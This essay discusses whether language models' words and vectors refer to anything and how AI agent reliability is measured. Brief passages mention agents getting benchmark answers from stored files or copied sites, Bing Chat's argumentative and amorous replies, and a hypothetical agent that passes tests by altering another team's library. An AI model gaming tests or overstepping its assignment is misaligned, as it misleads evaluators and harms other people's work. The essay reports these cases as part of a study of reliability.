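In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the "symbol grounding problem" for programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He compared such a program to someone who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese words, so the learner can keep looking words up without ever finding out what any of them stands for. A Chinese speaker can read the entries as statements about the world, but that meaning comes from the speaker. Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have meaning that doesn't depend on someone interpreting them. The philosopher John Searle had used a similar story, the Chinese room, to argue that a program cannot understand language. Harnad's question is narrower, since a symbol might have a meaning in a system that understands nothing.

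Harnad thought a system could solve the problem by connecting some of its symbols to perception. It would store traces of how objects look and learn which features separate one category from another. It could then learn other words by description. If it could already recognise horses and stripes, for example, it could learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes".

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, although it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one islander. It manages small talk well enough, because that follows familiar patterns. Then the other islander writes that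 a bear is chasing her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give useful advice.

The two authors require more than Harnad did. As Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, summarises them, they define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate. Put together, the two versions of the objection run as follows:

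1. Training gives a language model only the forms of words and the patterns among them.
2. Words have a meaning for the system itself only if something connects them to things or intentions outside language.
3. Patterns among words cannot supply that connection.
4. Therefore a language model's words have no meaning of their own.

The octopus story also includes a prediction that the missing connection will sooner or later make the system fail. The bear is no longer a good example of such a failure, because a current assistant can offer reasonable advice about fending one off. The octopus had read the messages of two people, whereas developers train language models on text that includes a great deal about bears, sticks and self-defence. Bender and Koller could reply that the assistant is only recombining what people with experience of bears have written. That may be so, but then the advice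 is not evidence either way about whether the word "bear" refers to bears. Whether the words refer to anything is a separate question from whether the lack of perception makes the system fail, and the two need different evidence.

### Meaning as a role, and meaning by inheritance

In a 2022 paper, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role among other concepts, and that meaning does not require a connection to things. People know what "perpetual motion machine" means, for instance, although no such machine exists. A language model can represent such roles because its training places words in a high-dimensional space according to how people use them.

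Conceptual roles explain the meaning of some words well. The meaning of "and" plausibly consists of the inferences it permits. But suppose that every text in the world swapped "left" and "right". The relations among words would stay the same, since the swap only relabels them, and a model trained on those texts would learn the same structure. Yet "turn left" would mean the opposite, and a robot that followed the old meaning would turn the wrong way. Conceptual roles therefore leave out something that an acting system needs.

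Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, disputes the claim that patterns among words can never amount to meaning. He argues that even a program that shuffles symbols mechanically must identify each symbol and its position in a sequence, and he counts this as minimal semantic content. The argument shows that pure syntax is harder to isolate than Searle assumed. It does not show that a model's words refer to things in the world, because a system can reliably tell the character for "dog" from the character for "cat" without any link to either animal.

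Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) instead deny that training supplies only forms. By Rhee's account, they hold that the strings in the training data come with a history of people using them to refer. A speaker can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him or knowing much about him, because the name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that starts with Peano. A language model's output is part of such a chain, whereas ants that happened to trace "Peano" in the sand would refer to nobody, because their marks would have no connection to one. Steffen Koch (2025) develops the idea for proper names and some other terms.

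The inheritance argument removes one common reason for scepticism, which is that a model has had no direct contact with the things it names. If reference required personal acquaintance, hardly anyone could refer to Napoleon or to electrons. But a model may not meet the other conditions for joining the chain. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's original account, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the person it already names, and philosophers disagree about whether a model intends anything.

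Even a printed or recorded sentence about Peano refers to him, because it inherits that reference from the history of his name. An engineer cares more about whether the internal states that determine the model's next action are about anything, and the history of a word does not settle that.

### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the vectors inside a transformer are about anything outside the network, as Harnad had asked about symbols. The peer-reviewed version (2026) argues that they can be, even if the model has no body and trains only on text.

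They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements that involve dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The concept another speaker has in mind, which the two compare as they talk |
| Epistemic | Stored facts about dogs, for instance in a database |

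They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. The other four connect one representation to another, which leaves open how any representation comes to be about the world. Even Harnad's own solution has this problem. If a system connects the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog, someone still has to explain why the image is about dogs.

The criticism of Harnad is a little hasty, because his proposal includes the sense organs or cameras that put the system in contact with dogs, and that contact produces the stored image. A defender can also say that learning from testimony works only for a learner who already has some words grounded in experience. On this view, such a learner can understand "zebra" without having seen one, but someone who has experienced nothing can only connect words to other words, as a dictionary does. Coelho Mollo and Millière need a theory of reference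 that explains why this defender is wrong.

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explains what a state represents by what it has the function of doing. It sets two conditions. First, the state must carry information about something in the world. Second, a process of selection or learning must have kept the state because it carries that information. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but pumping is their function because it helped past animals with hearts to survive. In the same way, certain neurons in the visual cortex represent edges because evolution kept them for responding to edges. The second condition makes error possible, because a state can misrepresent something only if it has a function to fail at. A neuron that fires when there is no edge has failed at its function and misrepresents the scene.

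A language model meets the first condition indirectly. Texts carry information about the world because people write about it, and even the order of their sentences tends to follow the order of events. People also rely on indirect connections. Hardly anyone has handled enriched uranium, but people can still think about it because they have learned about it from teachers and books. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the model as one more link in the chain that runs from the world through people and their texts.

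The second condition is harder, because training to predict the next token rewards the correct token whether or not the resulting statement is true. Their main argument relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training in which people rank the model's answers by norms such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Some of the questions have only one true answer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings and then replaces the raters during training.

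Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. The raters prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" because Canberra is the capital. Training strengthens whatever internal states led to "Canberra", so these states persist because they carry correct information about Australia. If the model later answers "Sydney", it has failed at one of its functions. This does not require the model to be accurate, since a state whose function is to track the facts can still track them badly.

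The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning could determine whether a model's words mean anything, since pre-training gives models most of their abilities and fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure that improves performance on particular tasks. This is less odd on a historical theory, under which even a short period of learning can give a state a new function. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out in a later blog post that fine-tuning has become much less marginal since 2023.

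They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training itself favours internal states that track what the text is about, at least where the subject has a clear structure. People can describe any one situation in a huge number of ways, and a network that memorised all the wordings would need far more capacity than one that kept track of the situation and predicted the wording from that. Their best example is the Othello network, which learned to track the board from lists of moves. They expect such tracking only in limited domains, and the incoherent street maps that other small networks learned from taxi routes support that caution.

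### Whose success is it?

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2026) argues that teleosemantics works for animals because their own survival depends on tracking flies or predators. The paper's example is a frog, which goes hungry if it snaps at shadows. A language model's training depends instead on whether people like its sentences, so the model is connected to the world only through its raters.

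Part of this objection is easy to answer, because developers select a model's states by their effects, and it isn't obvious why selection has to work through hunger. Cojocariu holds that grounding consists in an organism's lived encounters with things. A child, for example, has met cats and has a stable pattern of experience of them before learning the word "cat". This view rules out language models from the start, but Cojocariu gives people who don't already accept it little reason to think that reference, as opposed to experience, requires such encounters.

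The point about raters is stronger than the theory behind it. Raters reward answers they believe. If most of them believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour "Sydney", and the states that produce that answer will persist because they match the raters' opinion. One can then describe the model's function as tracking what raters accept, which makes "Sydney" a success. This description agrees with the alternative, that the model tracks facts about Australia, wherever the raters are right, so the training history does not clearly favour the alternative. The raters' instructions mention truth, which is some reason to prefer the description about Australia, but the adjustments to the network depend only on the rankings.

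Post-training with automatic checks weakens this objection. When a program scores the model's code by running it, the reward depends on whether the code passes the tests, not on anyone's opinion of that answer. People still choose the tests, but that need not undermine reference, since frogs did not choose the flies they evolved to catch either. The case for reference is therefore stronger for states that track how programs behave than for states that track history or medicine, where the reward usually depends on someone's judgment.

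Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, raises a different difficulty. Engineers also tune the controller of a heating system so that its internal states guide successful behaviour. If selection for useful information is enough for meaning, the controller's states have meaning too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, because they claim very little for grounded states. A neuron that represents edges doesn't know anything about edges, and in their view a language model can have states about uranium without understanding, knowledge or a mind. But then a successful reply to Harnad would show less than people might hope, only that the model's states are in the same class as the neuron's, and perhaps the heating controller's.

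### Reference as a profile

So far both sides have treated reference as a link from a word to a thing. Rhee calls this "referential atomism" and thinks it misdescribes people as well as models. We can't see the link between "Paris" and Paris in another speaker's head, so we judge that someone is talking about Paris because they can answer questions about it, tell it apart from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and keep to the topic. Rhee calls this organised set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and practices a referential profile. It belongs to whole conversations as much as to single words.

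The second half of the proposal explains how a model could hold such a profile. People's dealings with the world shape their language, the language shapes the training data, and training turns recurring relations in the data into weights. The profile of the Golden Gate Bridge, with its city, appearance and history, would then exist as a pattern spread over many numbers, overlapping with the patterns for other things. The context determines which parts become active. Rhee cites research that found neurons involved in recalling facts and features that respond to particular entities. He treats these findings as indirect evidence and claims only that models may have a derivative kind of reference, which comes entirely from human practice.

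This fills a gap in the inheritance view. A chain from the model's "Paris" back to the city explains why the word refers to Paris, but not how the model avoids confusing the city with the town in Texas. Researchers can test how it does this with the same probes and interventions they have applied to beliefs. But the profile alone can't answer the original question, because a model can have a rich and consistent profile of Sherlock Holmes, who never existed. Something else must distinguish him from Napoleon. For that Rhee still relies on the chain of use, so a critic who regards inherited meaning as borrowed meaning will have the same complaint as before.

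### Where the lack of perception shows

A thought experiment by Coelho Mollo and Millière separates the question of whether a model's words refer to anything from the question of how well the model performs. Suppose someone fills an untrained network with random numbers that happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. In their view, the copy's states are about nothing, because no learning process gave them a function. Yet the copy would produce the same text as the original and succeed at the same tasks. If they are right, no test of performance can show whether a model's words refer to anything, and knowing whether they do would not tell an engineer whether the system will fail.

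The example of "left" and "right" suggests that text might teach a model the structure of a domain but not how that structure lines up with the world. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested something close to this in 2022. They gave language models small grid worlds drawn in text characters, with a few examples of what to call each position or direction, and then asked about new cases. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, could extend the examples to directions it had not seen labelled, even when the researchers had rotated the whole world. After seeing the numerical screen codes for some colour names, it could also produce roughly the right codes for others. Smaller models could not generalise in this way.

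These results suggest that a model with a good structure needs only a few examples to anchor it. The colour result is weaker, because many web pages list colour names next to their codes. In both experiments, the "world" was itself text, which has no weight, texture or smell.

Qihui Xu and colleagues studied those properties in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They asked language models to rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated. Some of the scales had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant or familiar a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to by sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body, and how much they use the hands, feet, mouth or other parts of the body with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on the non-sensory scales. Agreement was lower for the senses and lowest for movement.

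The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, all now several generations old. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had trained on images as well as text, agreed with people better on the scales related to vision. They also differed from the other two in size and much else, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images. But a generally better model should improve on every scale, so the link between image training and the visual scales makes the images a plausible cause.

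The study shows that text conveys some aspects of concepts better than others, but not that weakness in those other aspects makes an agent fail. A model can give poor ratings of how much people use their feet with a ladder and still write correct instructions for climbing one. This weakness should matter more when the output has to control a movement, because instructions for climbing a ladder leave out most of what the climber's muscles do.

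### What tools and cameras add

In an agentic system the model also receives tool results, such as the contents of a file its command opened. Unlike training text, these results depend on the file's current state. Inherited reference can connect the word "file" to files in general through a community's use of the word, but it can't determine which file "the one with the bug" is. The file path in the model's command can, because the harness uses it to find the file. If the path is wrong, the command fails or changes something else, and the next prompt may show the mistake.

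The whole system has a connection to its surroundings that the model lacks by itself. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, whether this connection changes what the model's states represent depends on learning. Attaching a tool to an already trained model gives its states no new learning history. The two authors tentatively suggest that examples in the prompt can give the states a temporary function, because a model that adapts to examples goes through something like a brief learning process. Reinforcement learning on whole runs is a clearer case, since it strengthens the states that led to a working repair.

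By the same reasoning, they claim that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient, since training on text can meet both conditions and adding an input does not create a function. CLIP, for example, learned from millions of photographs to match pictures with their captions. It succeeds if it finds the right pair, whether or not the caption is true of anything, so they consider it a poor candidate for reference. They say the same of SayCan, the kitchen robot whose developers never trained its language model on the robot's successes and failures.

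SayCan's value functions, unlike its language model, learned from experience which skills succeed in which situations, so an estimate that picking up the sponge will fail here is a good candidate for a state about the sponge and the arm. In the later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the base model, a planning module or the whole loop over time. They suggest that different parts may acquire content in different ways. For SayCan, that would mean the system has states about the sponge in front of it even though its language model has none.

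### Models that output movements

Vision-language-action models remove this division. A single network takes in a camera image and an instruction, and its output controls the robot. For example, Google DeepMind built RT-2, released in 2023, from a model trained on images and text from the web. The developers wrote each small movement of a robot arm as a short series of tokens, with numbers for the change in position, the rotation and the gripper. They then trained the model further on a mixture of web data and recordings of people guiding robots through tasks in an office kitchen. In use, the model receives the current image and the instruction, outputs the tokens for one movement, and receives a new image once the arm has moved.

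The developers ran about 6,000 trials. On tasks from the training data, RT-2 did about as well as its predecessor RT-1, which had far less web knowledge. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time on average and RT-1 32%. The web data therefore helped the robot apply its skills to new objects and settings, but RT-2 could still perform only the kinds of movement in the robot recordings. This fits the concept ratings, where text and images conveyed what things are like much better than how to move.

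Later models handle unfamiliar places better than RT-2 did. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its π0.5 model (2025) on household tasks such as putting dishes in a sink, with data from about 100 locations. In rooms that were not in the training data, it did roughly as well as a version trained on those rooms. A robot that can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen has evidently linked words such as "sink" to what its cameras show, in every sense that affects the task.

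Coelho Mollo and Millière think that this kind of training probably strengthens reference, because it keeps internal states that help the robot handle real objects. RT-2 complicates this argument because it learned mainly by imitation. Its training rewarded it for matching the recorded movement, not for getting hold of the cup. Matching a recorded movement is close to predicting a human author's next word. The people guiding the arm could see whether the cup was in the gripper, and the robot learned from their success much as a language model learns from the knowledge of the people who wrote its texts. Training that scores the robot's own attempts by where the cup ends up would answer Cojocariu's complaint about borrowed success more directly.

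Feedback from action undermines the claim that the system has only words to go on, so it answers Harnad's original argument that meaning requires a link to perception. It also gives defenders of teleosemantics a clearer case than human ratings do. But it does not answer critics who think meaning requires lived experience, or meet Bender and Koller's requirement that words express an intention to communicate.

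A system that checks the camera after each movement can correct a failed grasp whichever theory of reference is right. Reference would matter to an engineer mainly if the system's states turned out to be about something other than what its words suggest. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this a real possibility, since a model may track features that matter for its reward and divide the world up differently from people. For example, a robot trained only in kitchens with steel sinks might have a state that tracks shiny metal basins, which its designers interpret as "sink". It would do well in tests with steel sinks but fail when asked to put dishes in a white one.

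## How reliably the assembled system works

A household robot that handles steel sinks well and white ones badly can get a high average score if most of the sinks in the test are steel. An engineer who makes the robot part of a larger system needs to know which jobs it fails at and whether it would fail at the same ones tomorrow, and can't learn either from the average.

### What an average leaves out

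Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their attempts. Agent A always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest. Agent B has a 60% chance on every task, and each attempt is independent of the others. If an engineer runs every task eight times, the two look very different:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks solved in all eight runs | 60% | 1.7% |
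| Tasks solved in at least one run | 60% | 99.9% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give each task a score of

$$c = (2p - 1)^2,$$

where $p$ is the share of the runs on that task that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average of these scores. A task that always ends the same way contributes 1, and a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0. For Agent B, every task contributes $(2 \times 0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.04$.

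Agent A is usually easier to build on. If it handles refunds for an airline, the airline can find out which requests it gets wrong and pass those to a person. With Agent B, two customers with identical requests may get different answers, and the airline can't safely automate any kind of request.

But a sound verifier, like the programs that check plans, would reverse the comparison, because retries would help Agent B but not Agent A. Consistency matters most when results are hard to check, or when a failed attempt does damage that a retry can't undo.

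A sufficiently accurate agent must also be consistent, but agents are not yet that accurate on realistic tasks. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is reliable. For agents that sometimes fail, a lower bound that is not in the paper follows from the formula. If an agent's average success rate is $A$, its outcome consistency is at least $(2A-1)^2$, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can therefore score anywhere from 0.36 to 1, while one that succeeds 95% of the time must score at least 0.81.

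### Twelve measurements

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers ask how a machine fails as well as how often. They score agents on twelve metrics:

| Group | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way |
| | Action types | Whether the runs use a similar mix of actions |
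| | Action order | Whether the runs take those actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and the number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much survives a change of data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompt | How much survives a rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence, for example, goes with 80% success |
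| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | How far confidence is from the actual outcome, which reflects both of the above |
| Safety | Compliance | How many tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule |
| | Harm | How serious the violations are when they occur |

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and Brier scores. It leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average.

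The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The agent succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

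Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always choose the most probable token. The remaining variation comes from sources such as hardware rounding and server load. Agents that run at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest.

For the robustness tests, the researchers changed the conditions and divided the new accuracy by the original one, with a maximum of 1:

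- **Faults.** A program interfered with 20% of tool calls by simulating timeouts, server errors and similar problems.
- **Environment.** The program changed formats but not content. For example, it changed a field called "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and a departure time of 14:00 to 2:00 PM.
- **Prompt.** GPT-4o reworded each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of a hurried user. A careful question about the population of a capital city might end with "latest census pls".

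The fault test was milder than one in which the agent sees 20% of its calls fail. In the published pseudocode, the program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The chance that all three retries fail is $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 10.5\%$, so the agent would see only about 2% of its calls fail. Most models score close to 1 on this test, but this is weak evidence of how they would handle a search service being down for an hour.

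The prompt test has the opposite problem, because a rewording can lose information. In one example, from a stronger setting than the one used for the main results, "3 checked bags" became "a few bags with me". The rewording later gave the number but no longer mentioned that the customer wanted to check the bags. An agent that fails on the new request may have understood it but lacked that detail.

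### How much reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. Its newest models date from April and May 2026, and the team had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. The table combines Princeton University's figures for Google's models with those for GPT-5.5:

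| Model | GAIA accuracy | GAIA reliability | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 52.5% | 0.78 | 71.8% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 46.7% | 0.74 | 59.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 76.2% | 0.82 | 82.1% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 62.8% | 0.79 | 79.5% | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

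Accuracy on GAIA rose by 24 percentage points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reliability rose by 0.04. The two scales are not directly comparable, because average accuracy across all 15 agents ranges from 17% to 80%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even a very weak agent gets a fairly high reliability score, partly because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

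It is fairer to compare how far each score falls short of perfect. On GAIA, Gemini Pro's error rate halved between the two versions, while its reliability shortfall fell from 0.22 to 0.18, or about 18%. On τ-bench, the error rate fell by about 37% and the reliability shortfall by about 26%. Reliability therefore still improved less than accuracy, but the gap on τ-bench is much smaller than it first appears.

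The overall score also combines measures that not every user cares about. On GAIA, Gemini Pro's outcome consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.83, but the order of its actions became less consistent between runs (0.71 to 0.61). An auditor who has to follow each run would care about that drop, but for a user who only wants the answer, the agent has improved more than the overall score suggests. Rabanser and colleagues find that, across models, agents tend to choose similar types of action from run to run but vary the order.

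Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an outcome consistency of 0.86 on τ-bench. With only five runs, a task whose outcome is a coin flip scores 0.2 on average, so an agent would be expected to score about 0.86 if one task in six were a coin flip and each of the others always ended the same way. Such an agent is much closer to Agent A than to Agent B, but an airline would still have to find out which requests are unpredictable.

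Smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Princeton also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

Rewording questions still lowers agents' accuracy. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy on reworded questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88%. Models generally did better on τ-bench, perhaps because an airline database allows only a few sensible actions, while an agent on the open web that misreads a question slightly may start a completely different search.

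To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was. An agent that always reported its own average success rate $A$ would get a Brier score of $1 - A(1-A)$ on their scale, even though it could not tell one task from another. None of the four Gemini models in the table reached this level on either benchmark. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, scored 0.80 on GAIA, compared with 0.84 for the constant answer. GPT-5.5 matched it on τ-bench and did slightly better on GAIA. (The comparison with a constant answer is not in the paper.)

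For most of these models, the average success rate from earlier tests is a better guide than the agent's own assessment of each task. Recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones, but they are not consistently better at recognising which tasks they got wrong. On GAIA, the score for this ability, called discrimination, fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, where 0.5 is chance. The newer model fails less often, though, and its remaining failures may be harder to recognise.

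The benchmarks affect the results as much as a new generation of models does. Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 72% and its reliability from 0.74 to 0.81. On GAIA, the Princeton team found that agents could get the correct answers from a stored file or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and blocked both routes. They also corrected their formula for outcome consistency, which had scored a task zero if its runs disagreed at all.

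### Do errors compound?

Agents in these tests usually finish within minutes. LeCun has argued in talks since 2023 that longer outputs from a language model are bound to go wrong. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer somewhere from which it can't become correct, and that these errors are independent. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

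The same formula applies to an agent's steps. If 1% of steps contain a fatal error, the agent succeeds in 37% of runs of 100 steps and 0.7% of runs of 500 steps. Reducing $e$ makes longer runs possible, but the success rate still falls exponentially with the number of steps.

The algebra is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of irreversibly ruining the answer, a 10,000-token answer would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the planning tasks with disguised names, and its reasoning sometimes ran to tens of thousands of tokens. Either such tokens are extremely rare or, more plausibly, the model can recover from most errors by writing that the last step was a mistake and going back.

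Errors also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks involve an unfamiliar tool, and the agent makes a fatal error on 2% of steps in those tasks and no errors in the rest. The average error rate is still 1%, but the agent now succeeds in 57% of runs of 100 steps and 50% of runs of 500. At 500 steps, it fails nearly all the tasks with the unfamiliar tool and none of the others, much like Agent A.

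If the agent or its harness catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, the effective error rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and the success rate over 500 steps rises from 0.7% to 61%. The success rate still declines exponentially with the number of steps, and by 5,000 steps it is back to 0.7%. To avoid this decline, a system would need errors that stay correctable long after they occur, or checkpoints from which it can restart. The agent must also act on the errors it notices, and the belief-action gap in the maze experiments suggests that it sometimes won't.

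Errors that depend on one another can also make the system less reliable than the formula predicts. A false note in an agent's memory, for example, can cause further mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 produced argumentative replies and declarations of love in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. That system is now very old, and the researchers list how errors grow over long runs as an open question.

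### A test with time horizons

The research organisation METR measures how the success of AI models depends on the length of a task, defined as the time it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If failures occurred at a constant rate per minute of task length, a model with a 50% horizon of $h$ would succeed on tasks of length $t$ with probability

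$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

and its success rate would be 80% at $t = h \log_2 1.25 \approx 0.322\,h$.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR measured a 50% horizon of about 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on its original set of tasks. Given that 50% horizon, a constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

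A constant failure rate does not fit Claude Opus 4.5's results. A fall from 100% to 80% success over the first 27 minutes implies a failure rate per minute about 4.6 times as high as a fall from 80% to 50% over the next 262 minutes. The model thus failed more often at short tasks than a constant rate would predict from its performance on long ones.

This counts against the simplest version of LeCun's argument, but it doesn't prove that the model corrects its errors. METR compared different tasks and did not track the failure rate during a single task. Some half-hour tasks may be hard for the model whatever their length, and some five-hour tasks consist of many easy steps. A person's working time is also only a rough guide to how many steps an agent takes. METR estimated both horizons by fitting a curve to a limited number of tasks, which left the upper end of the 50% horizon especially uncertain.

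For an engineer, the 80% figure is more sobering. A model that could complete some tasks of nearly five hours still failed at about one in five tasks of roughly half an hour. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model with a shorter 50% horizon, had a slightly longer 80% horizon of 32 minutes. The better model therefore depended on how much failure the user could tolerate.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was then 320 minutes, but a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.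 METR also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

The 80% horizon has been growing too. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that it doubles every 4.2 months, so Claude Opus 4.5's weak result at 80% probably was not the start of a plateau. In most systems, a component that fails one time in five still needs a check or a person to catch its failures.

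### Unfamiliar conditions and longer work

The environment test was reassuring, as most models scored close to 1, but it made only small changes, such as writing a time differently. Rabanser and colleagues point out that it did not include new versions of a tool, reorganised databases or documents with a different layout. Larger changes have caused much worse failures elsewhere. Networks that could produce taxi routes through Manhattan failed after a detour, and frontier models did badly when first tested in the environments of ARC-AGI-3, which come without explanation.

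Changing the harness also puts a model in unfamiliar conditions, and it can affect the model more than any rewording. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. On its hard version, Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists 42% accuracy for the model with one harness and 33% with a more general one. With Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, the same model reached 78%, according to Princeton University, and cost about half as much to run as with the harness that scored 42%. *HAL*, the Princeton leaderboard that includes these results, declared the benchmark solved after some grading errors were also corrected by hand.

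Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness per benchmark, so an engineer who changes the harness has to measure reliability again.

On GAIA, the effect of longer tasks depended on the kind of reliability measured. The benchmark's easiest questions take one or two steps and the hardest take six or more. As the questions became harder, accuracy fell and, for most models, the cost of a run became less predictable. Outcome consistency rose for some models and fell for others; it can rise on hard questions because a model that fails every time counts as consistent. Robustness to faults and format changes had no clear relationship with difficulty.

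Six steps is still very short compared with office work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 professional workflows that involve several desktop programs and take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agent must work through the graphical interface, keep track of information across programs and produce the right final state. Earlier benchmarks mostly used short, narrow tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists four areas where agents fail in these workflows: keeping to constraints, handling intermediate information, dealing with hidden state and checking the result.

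The benchmark has two scores, which can differ widely. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains that binary accuracy counts only the tasks that the agent completes perfectly, while partial accuracy averages a finer score over all 108 tasks and gives credit for unfinished work. If every workflow has ten requirements and an agent meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, its partial accuracy is 90%, but it completes only about 35% of the workflows. An agent that completes nine out of ten workflows and meets no requirements in the tenth scores 90% on both.

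The gap between the partial and binary scores depends on how widely the failures are spread across tasks. An agent with a high partial score and a low binary score gets something wrong in most of its tasks. This may be acceptable if a person reviews the results and can quickly spot the mistakes. It is much worse if the agent has already sent an invoice with nine correct fields and a wrong amount.

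A score on OSWorld 2.0 also depends on which tools the agent may use. The official baselines mostly use only the graphical interface, but LongHorizon-Harness can also run shell commands on the same machine. This is sensible for a working system, since a command can rename 200 files more reliably than 200 series of clicks, but it makes the score less informative about whether an agent can operate a program that has no command line.

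Long conversations add another source of variation because the other party reacts to the agent. τ-bench includes this to some extent, and its agents can ask the customer for a missing detail. But a customer may also push for an exception, and an agent that gives in early changes the rest of the conversation. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends examining the whole run, not just its result. It also recommends measuring recoverability in systems that act on their surroundings or keep memories. None of the twelve metrics covers recoverability directly, although it may matter more for long work than making fewer errors.

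### Keeping to the assigned goal

A system can be accurate, consistent and robust and still do things that nobody asked for. Suppose an agent always repairs a failing test by changing a library that belongs to another team. Every run succeeds, so its outcome consistency is perfect, but the engineer who assigned the repair would not want to use the agent. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with good reliability scores can pursue goals that differ from the user's.

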